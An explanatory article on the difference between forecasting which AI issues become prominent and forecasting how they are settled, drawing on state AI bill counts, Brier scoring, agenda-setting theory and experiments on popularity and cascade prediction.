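# Forecasting which AI issues become prominent and forecasting how they are settled

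## Issue forecasts and outcome forecasts

An issue forecast predicts that a subject in artificial intelligence (AI) will gain or lose attention by a given date. An outcome forecast predicts how a matter will turn out, such as which law passes, how a court rules, what a model can do, or how large an effect researchers measure. Think tanks, law firms, journalists and forecasting platforms publish both, often side by side without distinguishing them.

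Suppose a policy analyst predicts in December that chatbots and children will be among the three subjects that US state AI bills address most often the following year. This is an issue forecast, and it would come true even if none of those bills passed. If the analyst also predicts that state X will enact a chatbot law by 30 June, that is an outcome forecast, which could come true even if legislators in every other state had lost interest in chatbots.

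Legislators can consider many bills on an issue and pass few of them. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, reported that New York legislators considered 76 bills in the five busiest AI topics of 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, tracked in 2025. The second-largest category was automated decisions and other high-risk uses, which includes bills against algorithmic discrimination. By July 2026 Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, was describing the "near total collapse" of broad protection against such discrimination, after Colorado legislators cut back the law they had passed in 2024. An analyst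 could have correctly forecast many bills on the subject and still been wrong to expect a wave of broad laws.

### Four agendas

An issue forecast is incomplete unless the forecaster says whose attention it is about. Political scientists use "salience" for how much attention or importance a group gives an issue, and "agenda" for the short list of issues a group attends to at a given time. The agendas that matter for AI are those of the public, the media, government and researchers.

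Pollsters measure the public agenda with survey questions. The best known is the most important problem question, devised by George Gallup in the 1930s, in which interviewers ask Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix up how much weight a person gives an issue (b) with how big a problem it is, which Wlezien treats as the gap between what the person wants (S) and what policy or events deliver (Q). The person names the issue for which b × |S − Q| is largest. Suppose a voter gives prices a weight of 0.5 and sees a gap of 0.4, for a product of 0.20, and gives chatbots a weight of 0.3 and sees a gap of 0.6, for a product of 0.18. The voter names prices. If inflation eases and the gap on prices falls to 0.2, the product for prices falls to 0.10 and the voter names chatbots,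 even though their view of chatbots hasn't changed.

Changing "problem" to "issue" in the question does not fix this, because the two wordings draw very similar answers (Jennings and Wlezien 2011, *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*). Other changes of wording matter much more. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues 2011) reports a September 2009 experiment that randomly gave members of a national panel one of four versions of the question. Asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. Asked which problem would be the gravest for the whole world in the future if nobody acted against it, 25% named global warming or the environment and 10% named the economy or unemployment. A forecast that the environment would top the public agenda would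 therefore have been right or badly wrong depending on which question was asked. Much of the worry about AI is also about the future and the whole world, so the standard question plausibly understates it.

Researchers measure the media agenda by counting stories. Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, in *The Comparative Agendas Project*, trace the method to a 1993 book for which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones coded more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings on nuclear power, pesticides and other topics. A later dataset covers only the front page of the *New York Times*. Boydstun, in *NYT Front Page Policy Agendas Codebook*, had to add instructions to the original topic scheme because its designers had in mind congressional hearings, which differ from news articles in form and substance.

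Hearings and bills are the usual measures of the government agenda. The Policy Agendas Project's *Hearings Codebook* requires coders to assign each hearing exactly one topic. This makes it easy to follow a topic over decades, but a hearing on children who confide in chatbots can be coded under only one topic, and anyone counting a different one will miss it. The research agenda is measured by the number of papers on a subject each year or by their share of a conference's papers. The share is the safer measure when total output is growing fast, since nearly every subject then gains papers.

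An issue can rank high on one of these agendas and low on another partly because the agendas differ in how many issues they can hold. A survey respondent names one problem or a few, and a front page holds a handful of stories. Fifty legislatures can take up hundreds of subjects at once, and a single legislator can introduce a bill on something few voters have thought about. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. A month later, in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for 2026, 1% of Americans named computers or technology. The groups also respond to different things. Lawsuits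 by parents had given legislators specific complaints about chatbots, while most voters were still more concerned about the cost of living.

Answers to the most important problem question also vary within countries. Cavari and Freedman studied individual answers in the United States and Israel and found that social and demographic factors explain part of this variation.

### The same year of bills, sorted four ways

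Naming the agenda is still not enough to make a forecast checkable. The invented forecast is about state AI bills, and analysts who counted the 2025 bills disagreed about the top three subjects.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves the legislatures, keeps the list of bills that many analysts start from and has published its own totals by topic (NCSL 2025). Gluck and colleagues charted 1,033 bills from that list by category and, separately, the Future of Privacy Forum's narrower set of 210, which focuses on bills that affect industry. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa used a University of Florida analysis.

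| Count of 2025 bills | Largest subject | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, own totals | Private sector use (475) | Government (251) | Criminal use (195) |
| NCSL list, charted by Gluck and colleagues | Health use (13.3%) | Government use (12.5%) | Education use (10.6%) |
| Future of Privacy Forum list, charted by Gluck and colleagues | Government use (14.6%) | Automated decisions and high-risk AI (11.7%) | Generative AI (10.9%) |
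| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Government's own use (20%) | Consumer protection (113) | Transparency and labelling (91) |

Government use is the only topic that appears in every row. Part of the disagreement comes from labelling. NCSL's topic totals add up to 2,223, about twice the number of bills, so many bills must carry more than one label. The rest comes from where each analyst drew the boundaries between topics. Chatbots made up 3.8% of the Future of Privacy Forum's list, and child safety came just below the top three in the Florida analysis. None of the four analyses has a category for "chatbots and children".

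The gaps between bill counts widened in 2026. In the month when the Future of Privacy Forum listed 98 chatbot bills, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported 22 chatbot bills and 188 deepfake bills, using figures from NCSL's tracker. Nobody has reconciled the two chatbot counts. The most likely explanation is that the compilers defined a chatbot bill differently, since legislators themselves were using at least eleven approaches to defining a chatbot.

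### What it takes to score a forecast

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. For the issue forecast, they would have to specify the tracker, its list of subjects, the date of the count, and how to count a bill with two labels. A usable version might be "On 31 December, chatbots will be among the top three subject categories in NCSL's database by number of bills, counting a bill once under each label it carries."

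The outcome forecast also needs rules, though fewer. "Enact" could mean that both chambers passed the bill, that the governor signed it, or that it took effect. Gluck and colleagues counted bills as enacted once both chambers had passed them and the final text was ready for the governor. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI that had reached that stage. "Chatbot law" is also ambiguous. The Future of Privacy Forum says five states enacted chatbot laws in 2025, while Brennen, who counts laws on companion chatbots (systems that simulate a friend or partner), says two. Defining both terms beforehand would leave very little to dispute.

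A forecast also needs a baseline to beat. The natural starting point is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Brennen reports that 14 states, or 28%, had enacted companion chatbot or similar laws by 1 July 2026. The same article reports more than 100 such bills, so the rate per bill was below 14%. The forecast is about a state, so the rate per state fits it better. Another baseline is a no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay the same. For the outcome forecast in 2026, that meant two states again, or a 4% chance for each state. For the issue forecast, it means that last year's top three issues will be next year's top three.

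The Brier score then turns a stated probability into a grade. It is the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. If the analyst gave state X a 70% chance:

State X enacts the law: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09  
State X does not: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasting 28% for each of the fifty states in 2026 would have scored 0.20 on average, though nobody could have known to choose that number in advance. The no-change forecast of 4% would have scored 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, because the number of states jumped from two to fourteen. A no-change forecast is usually hard to beat, but it can do badly in the year an issue takes off.

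Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. On the 0-to-1 scale that most people now use, a forecaster who believes the chance is p but states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, includes an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and the two scores are about 0.10 and 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale.

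The first invented forecast has a real counterpart that shows how much the baseline and the criteria matter. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University, which Brennen directs, predicted in its last annual report that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026. Brennen reports that they were. This looks like a success against the no-change forecast, since chatbots were a minor category in 2025. But Brennen was judging his own centre's forecast, and the article does not give bill totals for the rival subjects. It reports 28 data centre laws, twice the number for companion chatbots, but counts them separately from the AI laws. In the NCSL figures from March, deepfakes were far ahead. The forecast might have failed on another reasonable list of subjects.

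### Easier to get right, and more useful to have

Between issue forecasts and outcome forecasts, the kind that is easier to get right may not be the more useful one. A forecaster who gives the base rate for every state may score respectably but tells a company nothing specific to any one state. Brier observed that the most useful rain forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%, provided they turn out right.

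Whether issues or outcomes are easier to forecast depends on how specific the forecasts are. Gluck and colleagues divided their bills into 18 subcategories and also grouped the bills that regulate industry into four broad themes. A subcategory picked at random has a one in six chance of being in the top three, while a theme picked at random has a three in four chance. Technology-specific bills, the theme that contains chatbots, came second in 2025, so a forecast that "bills about particular AI technologies" would rank in the top three was correct even though chatbots themselves were a small item that year. Outcome forecasts also become harder as they become more specific. After 2026, "some state will enact a chatbot law next year" is close to certain. "State X will do so by 30 June" is much harder to forecast, and harder still if the law must also let parents sue.

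A fair comparison of issue forecasts and outcome forecasts has to use forecasts that are equally specific and measure how much each kind improves on its own baseline. Raw hit rates mostly reflect how cautiously people phrased their predictions.

The main pitfall is in issue forecasts, which are hard to prove wrong when they are vague. Suppose the analyst had written only that chatbots would be "a major issue" in 2026. The analyst could claim success by citing the 98 bills on one list, the 14 new state laws and the parents suing chatbot companies. A critic could cite the 22 bills on another list and the 1% of Americans who named computers or technology to Gallup. Neither could prove the other wrong, and the outcome could not be coded as the 0 or 1 that Brier's formula requires, because the analyst never specified whose attention counted, which list to use or what rank chatbots had to reach.

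## What agenda-setting research implies about predictability

A forecaster who has decided whose attention counts, and on which list, still needs a reason to expect one subject to rise and another to stay put. Since the late 1960s, researchers on agenda-setting (how some problems get attention while others don't) have proposed several. They were mostly explaining past episodes, and none of their theories gives probabilities. But each theory has implications for forecasting, and some of these conflict.

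### From the news to the voters

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the day. They also measured how much coverage each issue received in the newspapers, television news and magazines available to those voters. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97 for items that got prominent coverage. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972, and in a later overview McCombs counted more than 300 studies that documented the same influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important.

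Agenda-setting researchers concluded that the news strongly affects what people think about but has less effect on their opinions. If that is right, last month's coverage is decent evidence of what the public will focus on next month but poor evidence of who will win the argument. It should therefore be easier to forecast which issues become prominent than how they are settled, though only a few weeks ahead.

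The Chapel Hill result could not show which way the influence ran, since editors and voters might both have been reacting to the same events. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews later Swedish work that followed issues over time. Heavily covered issues came to seem more important to the public, but there was no such effect for issues low on the media agenda. So the theory offers little help with subjects that few journalists cover yet, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to catch early. For other subjects, it mainly replaces the problem of predicting public concern with the problem of predicting coverage.

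### The rise and fall of a single issue

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, and that most problems pass through five stages in almost the same order.

1. Before the public notices, conditions are usually at their worst, and only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Some dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings sudden alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
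3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and would take away benefits that many of them enjoy. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that people want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then some newer issue is usually entering its own alarmed stage.
5. The problem moves into a long limbo with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always survive.

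Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that harm only a minority, are caused by arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Companion chatbots plausibly have the first two traits. A forecaster who accepts Downs should therefore expect attention to them to fall at some point. But the stages vary in length, and Downs gives no way to estimate how long each will last, so his theory doesn't supply the date needed to score that forecast.

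Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it with 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which contained between 29% (natural resources) and 67% (the environment) of its events. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. The peaks came either during the period when the public was most concerned or just after it.

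In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Welfare had about nine events a decade before the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s. Housing is an exception, with 16 events in the 1930s and an average of 16 a decade after its peak in the 1940s. The data cover government organisations rather than public attention, and decades are coarse, but they support forecasting that activity will decline after a surge and stay above its earlier level. That forecast can beat assuming either that the surge will continue or that activity will return to where it started.

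### Windows and sudden events

Downs says little about why a government acts when it does. John Kingdon addressed this question in a 1984 book, after studying how health and transport topics reached US federal policymakers. He concluded that three "streams" have to come together, as the college textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* explains. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and changes of government. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have to get their proposal adopted before it closes.

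For a state chatbot law, the problem might be a lawsuit by parents, the solution a draft bill that another state has already tried, and the politics a legislative session with a willing sponsor. A forecaster can check each of these. Because all three are needed, there is also reason to avoid overconfidence. If each were in place half the time, independently of the others, all three would be in place together only one time in eight.

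Kingdon noted that some policy windows open on schedule, as when a programme comes up for renewal or a new administration takes office. These are about the easiest part of an agenda to forecast. Others open because of accidents or scandals, whose dates nobody can know in advance. Even in a scheduled window, what passes depends partly on which proposal is ready. Reading the bills already in circulation is therefore useful for forecasting outcomes, while the calendar may be enough for forecasting which issues become prominent.

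Thomas Birkland studied unscheduled events in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Because they learn of the event together, officials lose their usual head start, and groups that had been making no progress can use the event to press for change.

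Forecasters can use long records to estimate how often hurricanes occur, but they have no comparable records for AI accidents. A product launch can also make an issue prominent without hurting anyone, as ChatGPT's release did for general-purpose AI in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Many disasters never hold national attention for long, and some of those that do are followed by policies that don't directly address the problem. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a serious AI accident and still be wrong about which issue becomes prominent and what law results.

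### Long stability, then a burst

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted one theory to explain both the quiet years and the upheavals. They coded the congressional hearings and news stories described earlier for their 1993 book, which called the pattern punctuated equilibrium. They restate the argument in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*.

In quiet years a "policy monopoly" controls the subject. A small group has accepted authority over it, and the policy's favourable image makes critics look uninformed or irresponsible. Pressure from one side brings counter-pressure from the other, as a thermostat counteracts a change in temperature. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback, and it keeps policy much the same from year to year.

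A burst begins when critics attach a new image to the policy and take it to another "venue", an institution that can claim authority over it, such as a court, a different committee or a state government. The new venue's interest strengthens the new image, which attracts further venues. This positive feedback comes from two habits. People imitate one another, as when donors back the candidate who seems to be winning, and they attend to only a few sides of a complicated question at a time. When Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, advocates tied the vote to issues including labour standards, human rights, abortion and nuclear proliferation. A legislator whose attention moves from one of these issues to another may switch sides without changing their mind about any of them.

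Much of the action that led to the tobacco settlement began with legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and other states then copied. The jump in companion chatbot laws from two states to fourteen looks like a similar process, although the counts alone can't show that legislators were copying each other.

Baumgartner and Jones argue that the toy industry will always have crazes as long as children want the toys their friends have, but that no one can predict the next Pokémon. For AI, this would mean that "some obscure subject will take off next year" is a good forecast, but it is much harder to predict which one.

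### Sharp peaks and fat tails

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued that disproportionate attention makes tiny and huge yearly changes in attention or spending more common, and moderate ones less common, than in a normal distribution. The changes would follow that bell-shaped distribution if governments adjusted smoothly to events. On a chart, the pattern they described has a tall, narrow peak with "fat tails" on either side.

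*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) shows the pattern in almost 4,000 yearly changes across about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most of the changes lie between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, but some exceed 150%. The total federal budget follows a similar pattern. Of its 197 yearly changes since 1791, three were falls of more than 50% and five were rises of more than 150%. Many of the large shifts in the total came with wars, but spending in individual categories still changed sharply after 1947, when the total was fairly steady.

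Suppose a forecaster tracks twenty subjects on an agenda. Over a year, nine gain 2% in attention, nine lose 2%, one gains 60% and one loses 60%. A forecast of no change is off by 2 points on eighteen subjects and by 60 points on the other two. If forecasts within 5 points count as correct, its hit rate is 90%, but the two misses account for 120 of its 156 points of total error. Hedging by predicting a 10% rise for every subject would nearly double the average error, from 7.8 points to 15, because the forecast would be off by 8 or 12 points on the quiet subjects and by 50 and 70 on the other two.

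Researchers measure the shape with kurtosis, where μ is the mean of the n changes:

k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each deviation from the mean, so large changes count heavily. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9.8 for the twenty subjects. A normal distribution with the same spread would put fewer than two of the twenty within 2 points of zero and produce a 60-point change about once in 600 tries.

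Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, compared 15 data sets with 305,486 observations in all, including congressional hearings, news coverage, laws, budgets, elections and the stock market. Every data set had the tall peak and fat tails. They also ranked institutions by "friction", or how hard it is to reach a collective decision. For example, it is easier to get a hearing than a vote, and to get a bill through one chamber than through both. Institutions with more friction had higher kurtosis. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found the same ordering in each country they studied.

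Passing a law takes more effort than discussing an issue, so attention should move more freely than legislation. A no-change forecast should be right more often about laws than about attention, but its misses should be larger. Forecasters of legislation can therefore have a high hit rate without much skill. This argument doesn't extend to every outcome. AI capabilities, for example, can change without legislative approval.

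Social Security, the US public pension system, is an example of friction in policymaking. After major amendments in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for expansion, committees held hearings, and legislators introduced 54 bills in 1941 and 17 in 1943, but Congress enacted only two very minor adjustments. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77%, and real spending on the programme grew by 25% and 37% over the next two fiscal years. Someone who predicted "no major reform" every January from 1940 to 1950 would have been wrong only in 1950. Forecasts of the issue's prominence would have been less reliable, because attention to it rose and fell throughout the decade.

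The fatness of the tails is less certain. Jones and colleagues found that budget changes best fit a power law and that everything else best fit a double-exponential distribution, which has thinner tails. Suppose one change in ten exceeds 10 points. Under a double-exponential distribution, one in 10,000 exceeds 40 points, compared with one in 160 under a power law in which doubling the size cuts the frequency to a quarter. The budget pattern appears in many Western democracies, according to *A general empirical law of public budgets*. But Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, urge caution about finding power laws in such data, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about how best to measure the tails. A forecaster can rely on bursts being much more common than a bell curve implies, but not on any exact figure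 for the largest ones.

### Whether agendas turn over faster now

If public attention has become more volatile, past stability is a poor guide and the no-change forecast should be getting worse. Camargo, Hale and colleagues (2018), in *Volatility in the Issue Attention Economy*, looked for rising volatility in Britain and Germany. They used polls, monthly in Britain and quarterly in Germany, that asked what the country's most important issue was. They also used more than 700,000 articles from the *Guardian* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which software sorted into 50 topics by patterns of word use.

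They separated two things that people tend to call volatility. One is how many issues share attention at a given moment, which they call the effective number of issues. It equals 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the attention shares p. Four issues with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one issue has 70% of attention and three others have 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6.

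The other is novelty, which measures how far the current period's shares of attention, p, have moved from the previous period's, q, and is calculated as Σ p log₂(p/q). Suppose an issue jumps from 5% of attention to 30% in one month, while the other issues shrink in proportion. Novelty that month is 0.47. If the issue instead makes the same total gain by climbing 5 points a month for five months, novelty never exceeds 0.03.

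In the British polls, the effective number of issues grew slowly, from around 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. In the German polls, it rose from around 9 in 2010 to around 12 in 2014, then fell steeply in 2015, when migration came to dominate. Novelty in the polls showed no trend in either country. In Britain it spiked after the IRA attacks of 1990–91 and the attacks of September 2001, but rose only slightly with the 2008 financial crisis, because the economy took about a year to climb from middling importance to the top. Novelty held steady in the *Guardian* from 2013 to 2018 and rose slowly in *Der Spiegel*, mostly in the 1960s, with an unexplained jump in 2010.

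The public's attention has spread over more issues but does not shift between them any faster, so on this evidence a no-change forecast of a national poll is no less accurate than it used to be. In the financial crisis, a forecaster who noticed public concern about the economy rising in early 2008 still had months to make a useful prediction, whereas a terrorist attack comes without such warning.

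Camargo and colleagues excluded issues that entered the British polls after 1990 or the German polls after 2012. This keeps the series comparable, but it is a serious limitation for forecasting because it leaves out many of the new issues a forecaster would be trying to spot. They also call the analysis preliminary and didn't test any forecasts.

### Swedish opinion pages after ChatGPT

AI was a new issue in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces mentioning AI published between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which only 74 were really about AI. Three researchers, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these up and recorded whether each piece's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

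| Authors' affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The table reproduces the published figures, and some rows don't add up to their totals. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and most of the growth was in pieces on short-term risk. Academics wrote more than twice as many pieces as politicians, and no politician wrote a piece mainly about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on long-term risk.

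A study of mostly American news by Dennis Nguyen, which Bruinsma and colleagues discuss, found mentions of AI risk declining at the end of its data in 2020–21. A forecaster who extended that decline would have missed the surge, although the comparison is loose because news reports differ from opinion pieces. The mathematician also makes forecasting harder, because on a small agenda one persistent writer can account for a good part of what looks like a trend.

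The results also suggest that the people who raise an issue may not be the ones who settle it. Swedish academics led the debate, but the rules came from the EU, whose parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. Following university researchers would have helped forecast the topics of Swedish opinion pages, but following EU institutions would have been more useful for forecasting Swedish AI law.

The sample is small, and the coders divided the articles between them, so there is no measure of their agreement. The data also end less than a year after ChatGPT's release, too early to see whether the decline that Downs described followed.

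### What holds still and what doesn't

The theories agree most about subjects that are already prominent. Agendas have little room, and issues already on them tend to stay. Economic worries ranked first in both the 2009 survey experiment and the 2026 poll of congressional staff, so a forecast that they will rank high again is very likely to be right. Scheduled policy windows also make forecasting easier, as do problems that build slowly, like the 2008 crisis.

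Limited room on the agenda makes it harder to predict which new issues will become prominent. Hilgartner and Bosk treat public attention as a scarce resource. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", and problems compete constantly to get in. Whether chatbots reach the top three therefore depends on how much attention deepfakes, data centres and everything else are getting, and a forecaster who understands chatbots perfectly can be wrong because of a war. Imitation adds to the difficulty, since it can turn small early differences into large ones. Researchers have also examined this process in experiments on popularity.

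Both sides can be right because they are talking about different forecasts. A forecast of next year's top ten issues that copies this year's list will probably be mostly correct, but it will miss the new entries, which are the ones worth predicting.

Agenda-setting theory can't establish how often a careful observer could spot the new entries in advance. Kingdon's windows are much easier to identify after they have opened, and a burst of the kind Baumgartner and Jones describe is only certain once it has happened. The theories also don't compare the accuracy of issue forecasts and outcome forecasts. The friction result describes how the quantities move but doesn't measure how well people predict them.

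Even perfect knowledge of the tails would, by itself, improve forecasts only slightly. If one subject in ten bursts each year, a forecaster who gives every subject a 10% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a no-change forecaster who gives every subject 0%. Doing much better would require knowing which subjects will burst.

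## Controlled tests of predicting popularity, research topics and research results

Anyone explaining why an issue became prominent has only one history to look at. If chatbots had stayed a minor subject in 2026, commentators would have found reasons for that too. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running eight separate copies of the same artificial market.

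### Eight histories of the same songs

Music Lab, a website built for the experiment, let 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Visitors were randomly assigned either to see only the names of the bands and songs or to enter one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and what they picked. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts.

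Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then with the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made their popularity more noticeable. Both times, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts, and the ranked column increased the inequality.

To measure unpredictability, they took a song's share of all downloads in each world and averaged the gaps between every pair of worlds. If a song took 2% of downloads in one world, 3% in a second and 10% in a third, the gaps would be 1, 8 and 7 points, for an average of 5.3. For comparison, they randomly split the visitors who saw no counts into two halves 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and even more with the ranked column.

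Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. If AI issues behave like this, someone who understood the merits of every issue could rule some out but would still struggle to say which of the rest would reach the top three. The winner in each world would also look inevitable afterwards, because people agree more when they see each other's choices. Salganik and colleagues suspect that music and film experts fail to pick hits because of this social influence, not because they lack skill.

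The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI issues, since a song is free to download and an AI issue can also rise because of a lawsuit or an accident, regardless of who else is paying attention. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are critics and advertising and people talk to each other.

A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A widely read prediction that an AI subject will dominate next year could plausibly help make that happen, although a think tank's list is a much weaker signal than a download count beside every song.

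### How far a post will spread

Researchers who study social media can compare how millions of posts spread, though they can't rerun events either. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only what was known before anyone had reposted it. Using 852 million tweets from February 2015, they trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

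They scored the models by R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A model's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. Using only information about the content, including its topic and how earlier tweets of the same link had done, gave an R² below 0.05. Using basic facts about the person posting, such as their number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that person in the past raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete data. An R² of 0.48 cuts the squared error roughly in half, but the typical error only by about 28%.

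The model's remaining error might have come from missing data or from luck. To tell which, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion posts on a network of 7 million accounts, where they knew exactly how contagious each post was and who had started it. When all posts were equally contagious, a perfectly informed forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every value, probably because more contagious posts reach sizes that are larger and more erratic. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness lowered it further.

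The exact ceilings depend on a simplified model of how people share things. But Twitter in 2015 offered far more data than anyone has about why legislators or editors take up a subject, so forecasts made before an AI issue attracts notice are unlikely to do much better.

Forecasts improve a lot once a post has started to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied photos that Facebook users had shared with friends. Most posts spread very little, so always predicting that a post will stay small is nearly always right but useless. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked whether a photo that had reached k shares would reach 2k. The number of shares per photo has a fat tail, like the yearly changes in attention described earlier, and follows a power law with an exponent α of about 2. Under a power law, half of the photos that reach k shares go on to reach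 k × 2^(1/(α − 1)), which is 2k when α is 2. Guessing is therefore right about half the time, however large k is.

For 150,572 photos with at least five shares, a model predicted whether each photo would reach ten shares with 79.5% accuracy. Using only the speed of the first five shares gave 78.0% accuracy, while using only the content of the photo and its caption gave 55.8%. Predictions were more accurate for photos that already had more shares, so it was easier to predict whether a photo would go from 25 shares to 50 than from 5 to 10.

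Cheng and colleagues also found a natural version of Music Lab, in which different people had uploaded the same photo. One or a few copies usually got most of the shares. Given the first few shares of ten copies, their model picked the copy that would be shared most 49.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This is compatible with Music Lab, where outcomes were unpredictable from what anyone could know at the start.

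The same trade-off applies to AI issues. An analyst who waits until several legislatures have introduced chatbot bills will forecast the subject's rise more accurately than one who writes before the first bill, but clients will have less time to use the forecast. Similarly, a film's opening weekend is a good predictor of its total revenue, but it comes too late to help the studio improve the film.

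### Which ideas researchers will combine next

Research agendas are easier to trace than public ones because papers have dates and abstracts. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built a network of concepts from 143,000 AI papers published from 1992 to 2020. Software extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts. The researchers linked two concepts if they appeared together in the title or abstract of at least one paper, which gave about 18 million links.

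Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods, several of them from a 2021 competition called Science4Cast. Using the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, each method had to rank 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet combined, according to how likely they were to be linked by 2021. The best methods gave machine-learning models hand-picked features of the network, such as how many partners each concept already had and how many partners the two concepts shared.

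The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and they passed 0.995 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. Krenn and colleagues checked whether future data had leaked into the test and found no leaks, but they did not explain the near-perfect score.

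Much of this success needs no machine learning. One of the ten methods scored each pair of concepts by adding the number of partners each already had, so a concept with 500 partners and one with 300 scored 800 together. This beat some of the trained models, and counting the partners that two concepts shared came close to the best method. Both rules resemble the no-change forecast, since they assume that popular concepts will keep gaining partners.

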